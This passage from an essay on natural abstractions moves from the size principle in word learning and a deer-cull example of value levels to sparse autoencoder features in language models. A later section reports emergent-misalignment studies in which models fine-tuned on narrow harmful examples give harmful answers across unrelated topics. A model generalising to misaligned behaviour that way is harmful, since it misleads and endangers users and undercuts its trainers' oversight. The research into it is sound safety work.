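Botanists later found that trees don't form a single lineage, and that oaks are more closely related to strawberries than to pines. Anyone who had taken "tree" to mean a lineage would have had to exclude the pines or include the strawberries. People kept using the word for tall woody plants. That was probably sensible, but centuries of pointing at oaks and pines hadn't settled which meaning was right, because nobody had needed to separate the two.

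### The size principle

Even so, people usually work out which level a speaker means. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) ask how a child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian "dog" can tell what the word covers. It could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, or even all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse.

Their answer combines what the learner expects in advance with how well each meaning predicts the examples. Let h be a possible meaning, n the number of examples, and size(h) the number of things that h covers. If the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers, their probability is

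P[examples | h] = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

when h covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A narrow meaning gains on a broad one with every example that fits both. If "fep" meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for the first four feps to be Dalmatians.

Suppose there are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, each group including the one before. Before seeing any feps, the learner gives these meanings probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, because words for whole kinds like "dog" are common. To update after one Dalmatian, the learner:

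1. Multiplies each prior by 1/size, which gives 0.1/10 = 0.01 for Dalmatians, 0.8/100 = 0.008 for dogs and 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 for animals.
2. Adds these to get 0.0181.
3. Divides each by the total, which gives 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01.

With three Dalmatians, each prior is divided by the cube of the size instead.

| Examples of "fep" | Dalmatians | Dogs | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
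| One Dalmatian | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Two Dalmatians | 0.93 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| A Dalmatian, a terrier and a poodle | 0 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| A Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third Dalmatians don't rule out any meaning that the first one allowed. They change the answer only because they would be less likely examples if the meaning were broader.

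The calculation also depends on a short list of possible meanings. A learner who thought every possible set of animals equally likely would always conclude that "fep" covers exactly the animals seen so far, and would never apply it to a new one. Xu and Tenenbaum use this to show that generalising requires a prior concentrated on relatively few meanings. A shared set of natural abstractions could supply such a prior.

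### What adults and children did

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 university students. Each student helped a puppet who spoke another language pick out objects from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The student saw one or three examples of a new word and then chose everything else it applied to. In another experiment, 36 children aged three and four did a similar task with toys, in which an experimenter held up ten of the toys and asked about each. Children who saw only one example heard its name three times, so every child heard the word equally often.

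The table shows how often people extended the word to other members of the middle category, such as other dogs, and to other members of the broad category, such as animals that aren't dogs. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples | Adults, middle | Adults, broad | Children, middle | Children, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, such as a Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
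| Three of the same narrow kind | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different kinds of dog, or similar | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different kinds of animal, or similar | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Three examples were enough to move both groups towards the level the examples spanned. The single-example results suggest that adults start with a much stronger preference for the middle category than the 0.8 in the worked case. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, we can fit the adults' 76% and 16% by assuming that they thought the middle category was about four times as large as the narrow one and, before seeing any examples, about 13 times as likely to be the meaning.

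Children showed this preference much less, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may acquire it from experience with words. If so, adults guess the level from one example partly by relying on a convention among speakers, which a mind without that experience would have to learn.

The experiments show that people who already have a hierarchy can find the intended level in it quickly. They can't show that the list of levels comes from the world, because the objects belonged to familiar categories and Xu and Tenenbaum built their model's list of possible meanings from the adults' own ratings of how similar the objects were.

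### When the examples are not a random sample

The size principle assumes that the speaker draws examples at random from everything the word covers. Suppose the learner chooses the animals instead, points at three Dalmatians, and hears that each one is a fep. The learner would have picked those animals whatever the word meant, and the answers fit all three meanings equally well, so the probabilities stay at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

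Even a small doubt about the sample can matter. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker has only Dalmatians to show, perhaps because they are at a Dalmatian breeder's house. After three Dalmatians, the probability that "fep" means Dalmatians is then 0.52 instead of 0.99, and the probability that it means dogs is 0.42. More Dalmatians hardly change this, because a speaker with nothing else to show would keep showing them. One terrier that the speaker calls a fep would rule out Dalmatians as the meaning.

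A person training an AI system can make the same mistake. If all their pictures of a "healthy forest" come from one valley, a system that treats the pictures as a random sample will be too confident that the phrase means only that valley's kind of forest.

The size principle also helps little with part-whole hierarchies. There are as many dog heads as dogs, so three dogs fit "dog" and "dog's head" equally well. Xu and Tenenbaum's model leaves out heads from the start. Earlier experiments by Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel found that three-year-olds usually take a new word to mean a whole object rather than a salient part of it, which is close to the maxim that Quine attributed to the linguist.

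### A cull

The choice of part-whole level can change what an agent does. Suppose 300 deer live in a wood that has enough winter food for 200. A warden can leave them alone, cull 100 or cull 220. With these invented figures, the results would be as follows.

| Choice | Deer that die this winter | Herd in spring | Oak seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cull | 60, from hunger | 240, in poor condition | Deer eat nearly all |
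| Cull 100 | 100, shot | 200, well fed | Deer eat most |
| Cull 220 | 220, shot | 80, at risk from disease | Many survive |

An agent trying to save as many individual deer as possible this winter won't cull, one protecting the herd will cull 100, and one protecting the woodland will cull 220, even if all three agree on every number in the table.

Suppose the warden teaches an assistant what she wants by putting out a fire, cleaning a polluted stream and stopping a lorry from dumping chemicals. All three readings fit these actions, so the assistant could watch her do such things for years and still not know what to do about the cull.

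Some readings also agree only in some years. If 150 deer would starve without a cull, culling 100 means fewer deer die and also helps the herd. A record of such winters wouldn't show whether the goal was to save individual deer or to help the herd.

### Whether values have one level

The warden may not have a single level in mind either. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth says that he cares about high-level things such as people, trees and cars, not directly about molecules. This rules out the finest descriptions but still leaves deer, herds and woods as candidates. Many people care about a pet as an individual, a rare beetle as a species, and a landscape as a whole.

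A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested that an observer could describe a person at several levels and find different values at each. Wentworth gave the example of someone who talks about the utility function, or numerical goal, that they programmed into a robot. The phrase belongs to the speaker's own model, which specifies the level at which it applies. He thought the phrase clearly refers to something definite, though saying exactly what is another instance of the pointers problem.

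This works when the speaker has settled on a level. A warden who has never thought about culling may have no answer for the assistant to discover, and may have to form one when the question arises. Demski's suggestion seems to suit her better, because it relies on what she would endorse on reflection and leaves room for her to reflect first.

Wentworth agreed that human values probably don't rank every pair of outcomes. He represented such values as a set of complete rankings, in which one outcome is better than another only if every ranking agrees. The warden could have one ranking for individual deer, another for the herd and a third for the wood. These rankings don't agree on any of the three culls. But if fencing off a few seedlings takes away hardly any food, all three would rank leaving the deer alone and adding the fences at least as high as just leaving the deer alone. So values at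 several levels can still rule out some choices, but Wentworth noted that each ranking has its own pointers problem.

The structure of the world may also do less to narrow down concepts that depend heavily on people. A commenter on Wentworth's essay about testing the hypothesis thought a system could more plausibly learn "tree" than "justice" as a natural abstraction, because ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A speaker can at least show a listener a tree by pointing at it, but to understand what the speaker means by "justice", the listener has to learn about the speaker as well.

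### Ways to specify a level

A speaker who does have a level in mind can do more than point.

A teacher can vary the examples. A Dalmatian, a terrier and a poodle rule out "Dalmatian" and make "animal" unlikely. This requires no technical vocabulary and works with small children, but it depends on the learner assuming that the examples are drawn from the intended concept. It also doesn't separate a whole from its parts, since every example of a dog includes a head.

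Contrast cases are often better. If a terrier is a fep and a cat isn't, "dog" is the only one of the three meanings left, however the speaker chose the animals. But the speaker has to know which alternatives the learner is considering, because a cat doesn't separate dogs from a category that also includes wolves. Contrast cases can also separate parts from wholes. For example, a tree alone in a field is a tree but not a stand. The culls would serve as contrast cases for the assistant, because each of the three readings leads to a different verdict.

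Some contrast cases are hard to show. Quine's linguist can't find a rabbit without rabbit parts, and Wentworth's system can't show a person a picture of something that no picture reveals. A description in words could help in the second case.

A speaker could instead name the variables. "Whatever these two branches have in common" points to one tree, and "whatever these two distant stands have in common" points to something broader. This specifies part-whole levels directly. It fails if the variables have no natural latent, or if the listener divides the world differently. It also leads to the same regress as the hybrid theory of reference, since the listener must already know what a branch is. Two agents could end the regress by starting from something they share before they have any words in common, such as regions of space and time.

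Naming the downstream use works when the speaker knows what the concept is for. If the warden says she wants young oaks to replace the old ones, the assistant can work out that the woodland matters and that a herd of 80 is acceptable. He can then keep the coarsest description sufficient for that use, without guessing how much detail she wants. But the warden may forget to mention some uses, and her description of a use can itself be read at more than one level. "Young oaks" could mean these seedlings or a steady supply of seedlings.

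These methods fail in different ways, so a careful speaker would combine them. Someone teaching the assistant might say what the concept will be used for, show him varied examples of woods in good condition, and then ask what he would do about the 300 deer.

Discrete meanings make this easier, because the listener has only finitely many to choose from. With three nested meanings, any of the 900 animals that aren't dogs can separate "dog" from "animal". If meanings could have any size, only animals near the boundary of the intended meaning would separate it from its closest neighbours.

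A learner needs many more examples when the possible meanings vary continuously in size. Suppose "fep" covers the 10 Dalmatians and possibly more animals, with a total anywhere between 10 and 1,000. Before seeing any examples, the learner considers each doubling of the size equally likely. After n random examples, all Dalmatians, the probability that the meaning covers more than 20% beyond the Dalmatians is about 1/1.2ⁿ. This is still 58% after three examples, and it takes 26 to bring it below 1%. With the three discrete meanings, three examples were enough to identify the exact meaning with 99% probability.

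The learner in the continuous case also never gets the boundary exactly right, and twenty-six examples only make it likely that the mistake is small. A learner choosing from a short list is usually either exactly right or wrong by a whole level. Protecting the herd when the warden meant the individual deer is a large mistake, but the learner could discover it by asking one question about the cull. The length of the list for real concepts depends on the gaps between levels, which may be much less clear for herds and woods than for Dalmatians and dogs.

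## What trained neural networks show about level of detail

Wentworth proposes that inspectors look inside an AI system and aim its search for plans at a chosen concept. This would let them give the system a goal without pointing at examples. A warden who could do this to her assistant would connect his planning to his concept of a herd, so she would not have to worry about how he had interpreted her examples.

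The plan works only if the system has a concept at the level the inspectors want and they can distinguish it from neighbouring concepts. Researchers can study both conditions in today's language models by examining the models' internal features and how broadly they generalize a narrow lesson from further training.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

When a language model reads a piece of text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, because models seem to represent more concepts than the lists have entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

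1. An encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the current text. Most scores are zero.
2. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. A decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy x̂ of the activations x.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the scores)

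The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to work out which concept it seems to represent.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects how finely concepts split. In one case, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary for the same model had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

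The penalty on activity helps explain this feature splitting. Suppose a model represents an oak by adding a "tree" direction and an "oak" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A dictionary with a feature for each direction reproduces this sum exactly with two scores of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum needs a score of only √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary can therefore lower its loss by having a combined feature for oaks, another for birches and so on, with no feature for trees in general.

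### Whether one dictionary is the right one

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a set of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They used eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, for the small language model GPT-2, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

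Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructed the network's activations more accurately, the feature carried information it had lacked. If the reconstruction became less accurate, the feature repeated information already there, and the researchers could swap it with its counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries therefore add new concepts as well as splitting old ones.

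One way to test whether features are indivisible is to train a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. In one experiment, the second autoencoder had to rebuild each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 features from a list of 2,304 parts, using about four at a time. A feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

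Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size is correct, and that researchers should try several and choose the one that suits their task. The evidence against completeness is strong for the dictionaries they studied. The evidence against indivisible features is weaker, because the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. "German", "famous" and "scientist" describe Einstein but also fit Max Planck, so the unexplained variance may include much of what is particular to Einstein.

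Like the forester, an inspector who follows their advice would choose a level of detail that suits the task. Looking for signs of deception in a model may require a dictionary of a different size than looking for knowledge of chemical elements in the same model.

### Learning several levels at once

Inspectors would not have to make this choice if one dictionary kept both general and specific features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dictionary, built by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The main version has 65,536 features. Training requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and the same applies to the first 6,144 and so on through five sizes. The earliest features have to be general because they must describe every text without the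 later ones. Later features can specialise, but they cannot replace the early ones.

Bussmann and colleagues wanted to prevent absorption as well as splitting. In a small model of children's stories, an ordinary dictionary had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a larger dictionary, "Lily" got its own feature, and the general one stopped responding to that name. An inspector who pointed a system's search at a concept with such gaps would give it a goal that omitted some of the cases it should cover.

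They compared their design with an ordinary dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active features per word fragment in both. They tested whether features for a word's first letter kept responding to every word that began with that letter.

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

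The nested dictionary was also better than six alternatives at removing one concept without disturbing others, which is closer to what Wentworth's plan requires. First letters are an easy test, though, because everyone agrees on which words begin with E, and there are no similarly agreed answers for herds and woods.

The researchers also set the number of levels by choosing the five sizes. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting keeps the early features general but doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will reuse the same ones.

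Newer designs build in more of the hierarchy. *Digging Deeper* (2026) gives each top-level feature its own small dictionary, whose features can be active only when their parent is. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses an explicit tree of parent and child features and outperforms the nested design on measures of hierarchy, especially with small dictionaries. Such tools can make a model's concepts easier to read, but a tree found by a tool that can only produce trees is poor evidence that the model uses one. A design that ties each child to one parent also has trouble with cross-cutting descriptions. It would need separate features for old oaks and old birches, with nothing to mark that both are old.

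### The model, the tool or the world

A concept could split in a larger dictionary for three reasons. The model might represent only the narrow concepts, the dictionary-learning method might be biased toward narrow features regardless of what the model represents, or the world might have a finer level that a small dictionary misses.

There is good evidence that the tool causes much of this splitting. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the features in an optimal dictionary must satisfy under the loss above. They imply that no feature can be active only when another is, so the dictionary can't contain both "labrador" and a general "dog" feature. Either "dog" splits into separate breeds, or it shrinks to cover only the dogs that have no feature of their own. Splitting is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the general concept. Dorrell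 also showed that splitting can continue as the dictionary grows, until every direction in which the data lie has its own feature.

When a quantity is continuous, there may be no natural point at which to stop dividing it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a toy case in which the activations are points on a circle, as they might be if a model represented wind direction. With four evenly spaced features, a wind halfway between two of them needs scores that add up to 1.41. With eight features the total is 1.08, and with sixteen it is 1.02. Each doubling lowers the penalty a little, so a large dictionary can divide the circle into as many pieces as it has room for. The number of pieces would then reflect the size of the dictionary, not how many kinds of wind there are. Sparse autoencoders can therefore return what looks like a discrete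 list even where the claim that abstractions are discrete fails.

Dorrell's test on a real dictionary for GPT-2 shows that the text matters too. He found no violations of his conditions among about 14 million pairs of features on text like that used for training, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature was a narrow category in English text, where it responded to occasional French loan words, but a broad one in French Wikipedia, where it was active across much of the text, including whenever a certain grammatical feature was active.

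In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic that the tools can find features belonging to the model. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed list of "atomic" features, using only a few at a time, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for an observer to recover which ones are active. Under these assumptions, they prove that larger dictionaries recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common.

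They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a tiny vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, the person would then have to combine it with a second invented word, "nosidewalk". The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the vocabulary than the two invented words. They describe the everyday scene in two words instead of one, but a lone tree in one word instead of two. So a person with a larger vocabulary should go back to the ordinary words.

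The theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, and that a general feature lost to splitting will come back once the dictionary is big enough. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers. They found that:

- About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in each of the five larger ones (73% for one model and 69% for the other).
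- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. A standard statistical method that doesn't look for sparse features, principal component analysis, shared at most 15%.
- On three hierarchies (the first letters of words, places and biological species), both the broad and the narrow categories were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries.
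- A feature for text beginning with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then easier again. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features at once as the largest.

The last result is the most direct evidence about the cause of splitting, because the model stayed the same and only a setting of the tool changed. It also suggests why Dorrell's conclusion differs. His loss penalizes every unit of activity, so replacing "tree" and "oak" with one combined feature always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features but don't penalize activity below the limit, so merging the two features has no benefit when the limit is generous. They also assume that directions are distinct, which excludes dictionaries that keep dividing a circle into nearly identical pieces, so their theory may not apply to concepts that really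 are continuous.

The features that persist across settings are the best candidates for the model's own concepts, but the other 30% show that an inspector's list will be incomplete. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same model, so their results can't show that the features come from the world rather than from the model's training.

### How far a narrow lesson spreads

The level of a system's goals also depends on what it learns from training, and someone who could read its concepts perfectly would still need to know which ones training had changed. Fine-tuning experiments, which train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, show that narrow training can change a model more broadly than the examples suggest.

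In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful example can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. The paper also introduces new sets of narrow harmful examples for studying the effect.

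*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a later replication, describes three models, one fine-tuned in medicine, one in finance and one in sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field, eight times each. The answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

They also measured how fine-tuning changed each model's preference between a fixed harmful answer and a harmless one. The medical model had written these answers, but the other two shifted towards the harmful ones by nearly the same amount. On ten pairs they had set aside for checking, the average shift was 0.29 for the medical model, 0.30 for the financial model and 0.29 for the sports model. The three kinds of fine-tuning seem to have changed something similar in the models.

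The learners in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments did the opposite, inferring from three Dalmatians that a word meant Dalmatians. By the size principle, if "give bad advice" covers ten times as many cases as "give bad medical advice", every medical example favours the narrow reading by another factor of ten. But fine-tuning usually rewards a model for predicting the answer to each question, not for predicting which questions will come up. The fact that every question was medical therefore doesn't count against the broad reading, just as three Dalmatians wouldn't count against the word meaning "dog" if the learner had chosen them.

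As a toy example, suppose a model sets how harmful an answer is by adding two numbers that start at zero: g, which applies to every question, and m, which applies only to medical questions. If every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, training pushes g + m to 1. Each example raises both numbers equally, so they end at g = 0.5 and m = 0.5. The model is now half as harmful on financial questions as on medical ones, although its training included no financial questions. If the examples also include good answers to financial questions, training pushes g back to 0 and m up to 1. Like Quine's linguist, the trainer needs cases where the candidate meanings give different answers.

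Real networks are far more complicated, and training might favor the broad solution for other reasons. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution to one narrow fine-tuning task by varying the learning schedule, which controls how training proceeds over time. None of their strong runs produced a model that fitted the training examples at least as well and behaved better on broad questions. This is some evidence that a broad solution is easier to reach, but it comes from one task, and a narrow solution could exist that their schedules didn't find.

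Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict its behaviour on particular questions afterwards. So the concepts a model already has seem to influence how it generalizes from fine-tuning. The level of detail at which it generalizes depends on both the trainer's examples and the model's earlier learning.

In a December 2025 paper whose title begins "Weird Generalization", Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer with names from the time of the naturalist John James Audubon, many of them now out of use, when asked to name a bird. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model.

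Natural latents offer one explanation. In the text that language models learn from, old bird names mostly appear in old books, along with old spellings, old opinions and old science. The bird names and the rest of the page share information about when the page was written, so a model that has learned this already has a concept that accounts for its new examples. On this account, the lesson spread to a broader category that the training text had already made useful, rather than to an arbitrary one. A less capable model might lack the concept. That could explain the failure in Qwen3-8B, but so could a difference in how the models respond to fine-tuning.

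Calling these results "broad" can exaggerate them. One commenter objected that the strongest effects in Turner and colleagues' experiments crossed topics but stayed within requests for open-ended advice, while the effects on other kinds of task were weak. In the three-field replication, about 70% of answers outside the training field were not misaligned. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven. The fine-tuned models don't seem to have learned the lesson at the level of either "medicine" or "everything", which makes it harder for a trainer to predict what a narrow set of examples will teach.

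### Why models resemble one another

If different AI systems learn the same concepts, people inspecting a new system can expect to find familiar levels of description in it. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features form in different networks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few simple features, such as detectors for edges and curves, appeared in several networks trained on photographs. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

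In 2026, a critic of both proposals and of Wentworth's hypothesis argued that models resemble one another because they learn from records that people made at a human scale. People photograph things that are large enough to see, in light that human eyes detect, and they choose what is worth photographing. They write about the same things, so an image model and a text model can both acquire a concept of a car. The models also share some built-in preferences, such as a bias towards simple solutions.

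In the forest example, this explanation predicts that today's models will have a strong concept of a tree, because text and photographs contain many trees and comparatively few measurements of nitrogen moving through soil. A model trained only on simulations of molecules might learn very different concepts, even if it were describing the same forest.

The tests of sparse dictionaries don't settle the matter, because both explanations predict the overlap that Peng and colleagues found. They trained dictionaries on separate collections of text, but they used the same underlying model, and people wrote the texts in both collections. The same problem affects their suggestion that the theory may help explain why nearly all human languages have words for things like rivers, the sky and knees, since speakers of different languages also have similar bodies and live at the same scale.

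Their theory suggests how both explanations could be partly right. The atomic features belong to the model, but a dictionary recovers the most common ones first, and how common each one is depends on the data. In that case, human-scale text determines which levels an inspector sees first, though a larger dictionary may find others. This resembles the shared-set reply, with the data in place of the agent's goals.

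Defenders of convergence can answer that a capable system will eventually learn from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, so its concepts will cover every scale. The critic replied that people's instruments and interests would still have shaped the data, and that theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly. For example, treating light as rays predicts infinitely bright lines where the rays focus, as on the floor of a swimming pool. Treating it as waves avoids this, but physicists need further mathematical concepts to describe the fine fringes around those lines.

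The example is convincing evidence that extra concepts are needed between levels. It is weaker evidence that two systems would disagree, because any system that studied those fringes closely would need some way to describe them. The critic's case is stronger against the current evidence than against convergence in the long run. Nearly all the models researchers have compared learned from human records, so nobody knows how similar a system trained on very different data would be.

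A fairer test would vary the scale of the data but not the subject. Researchers could train one network on microscope images of a forest's leaves, another on satellite images of the same forest, and a third on both. They could then check whether the features of each of the first two networks could be recovered from the other, and whether the third kept both levels. If the microscope network had no feature corresponding to a stand of trees until it was also trained on the satellite images, the level would have come from the data. If the third network kept both sets of features with little change, that would suggest there is a shared set of levels and that different kinds of data reveal different ones.

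People who inspect present-day systems have less need to know why the systems' concepts resemble human ones than whether the resemblance will last. A system that learns mainly from people's text and pictures will probably have concepts close to theirs, whether the cause is the structure of the world or the human records themselves. If the records are the cause, the resemblance would be weaker in systems trained mostly on simulations, on instrument readings that no person has interpreted, or on data that other AI systems had produced without human examples.
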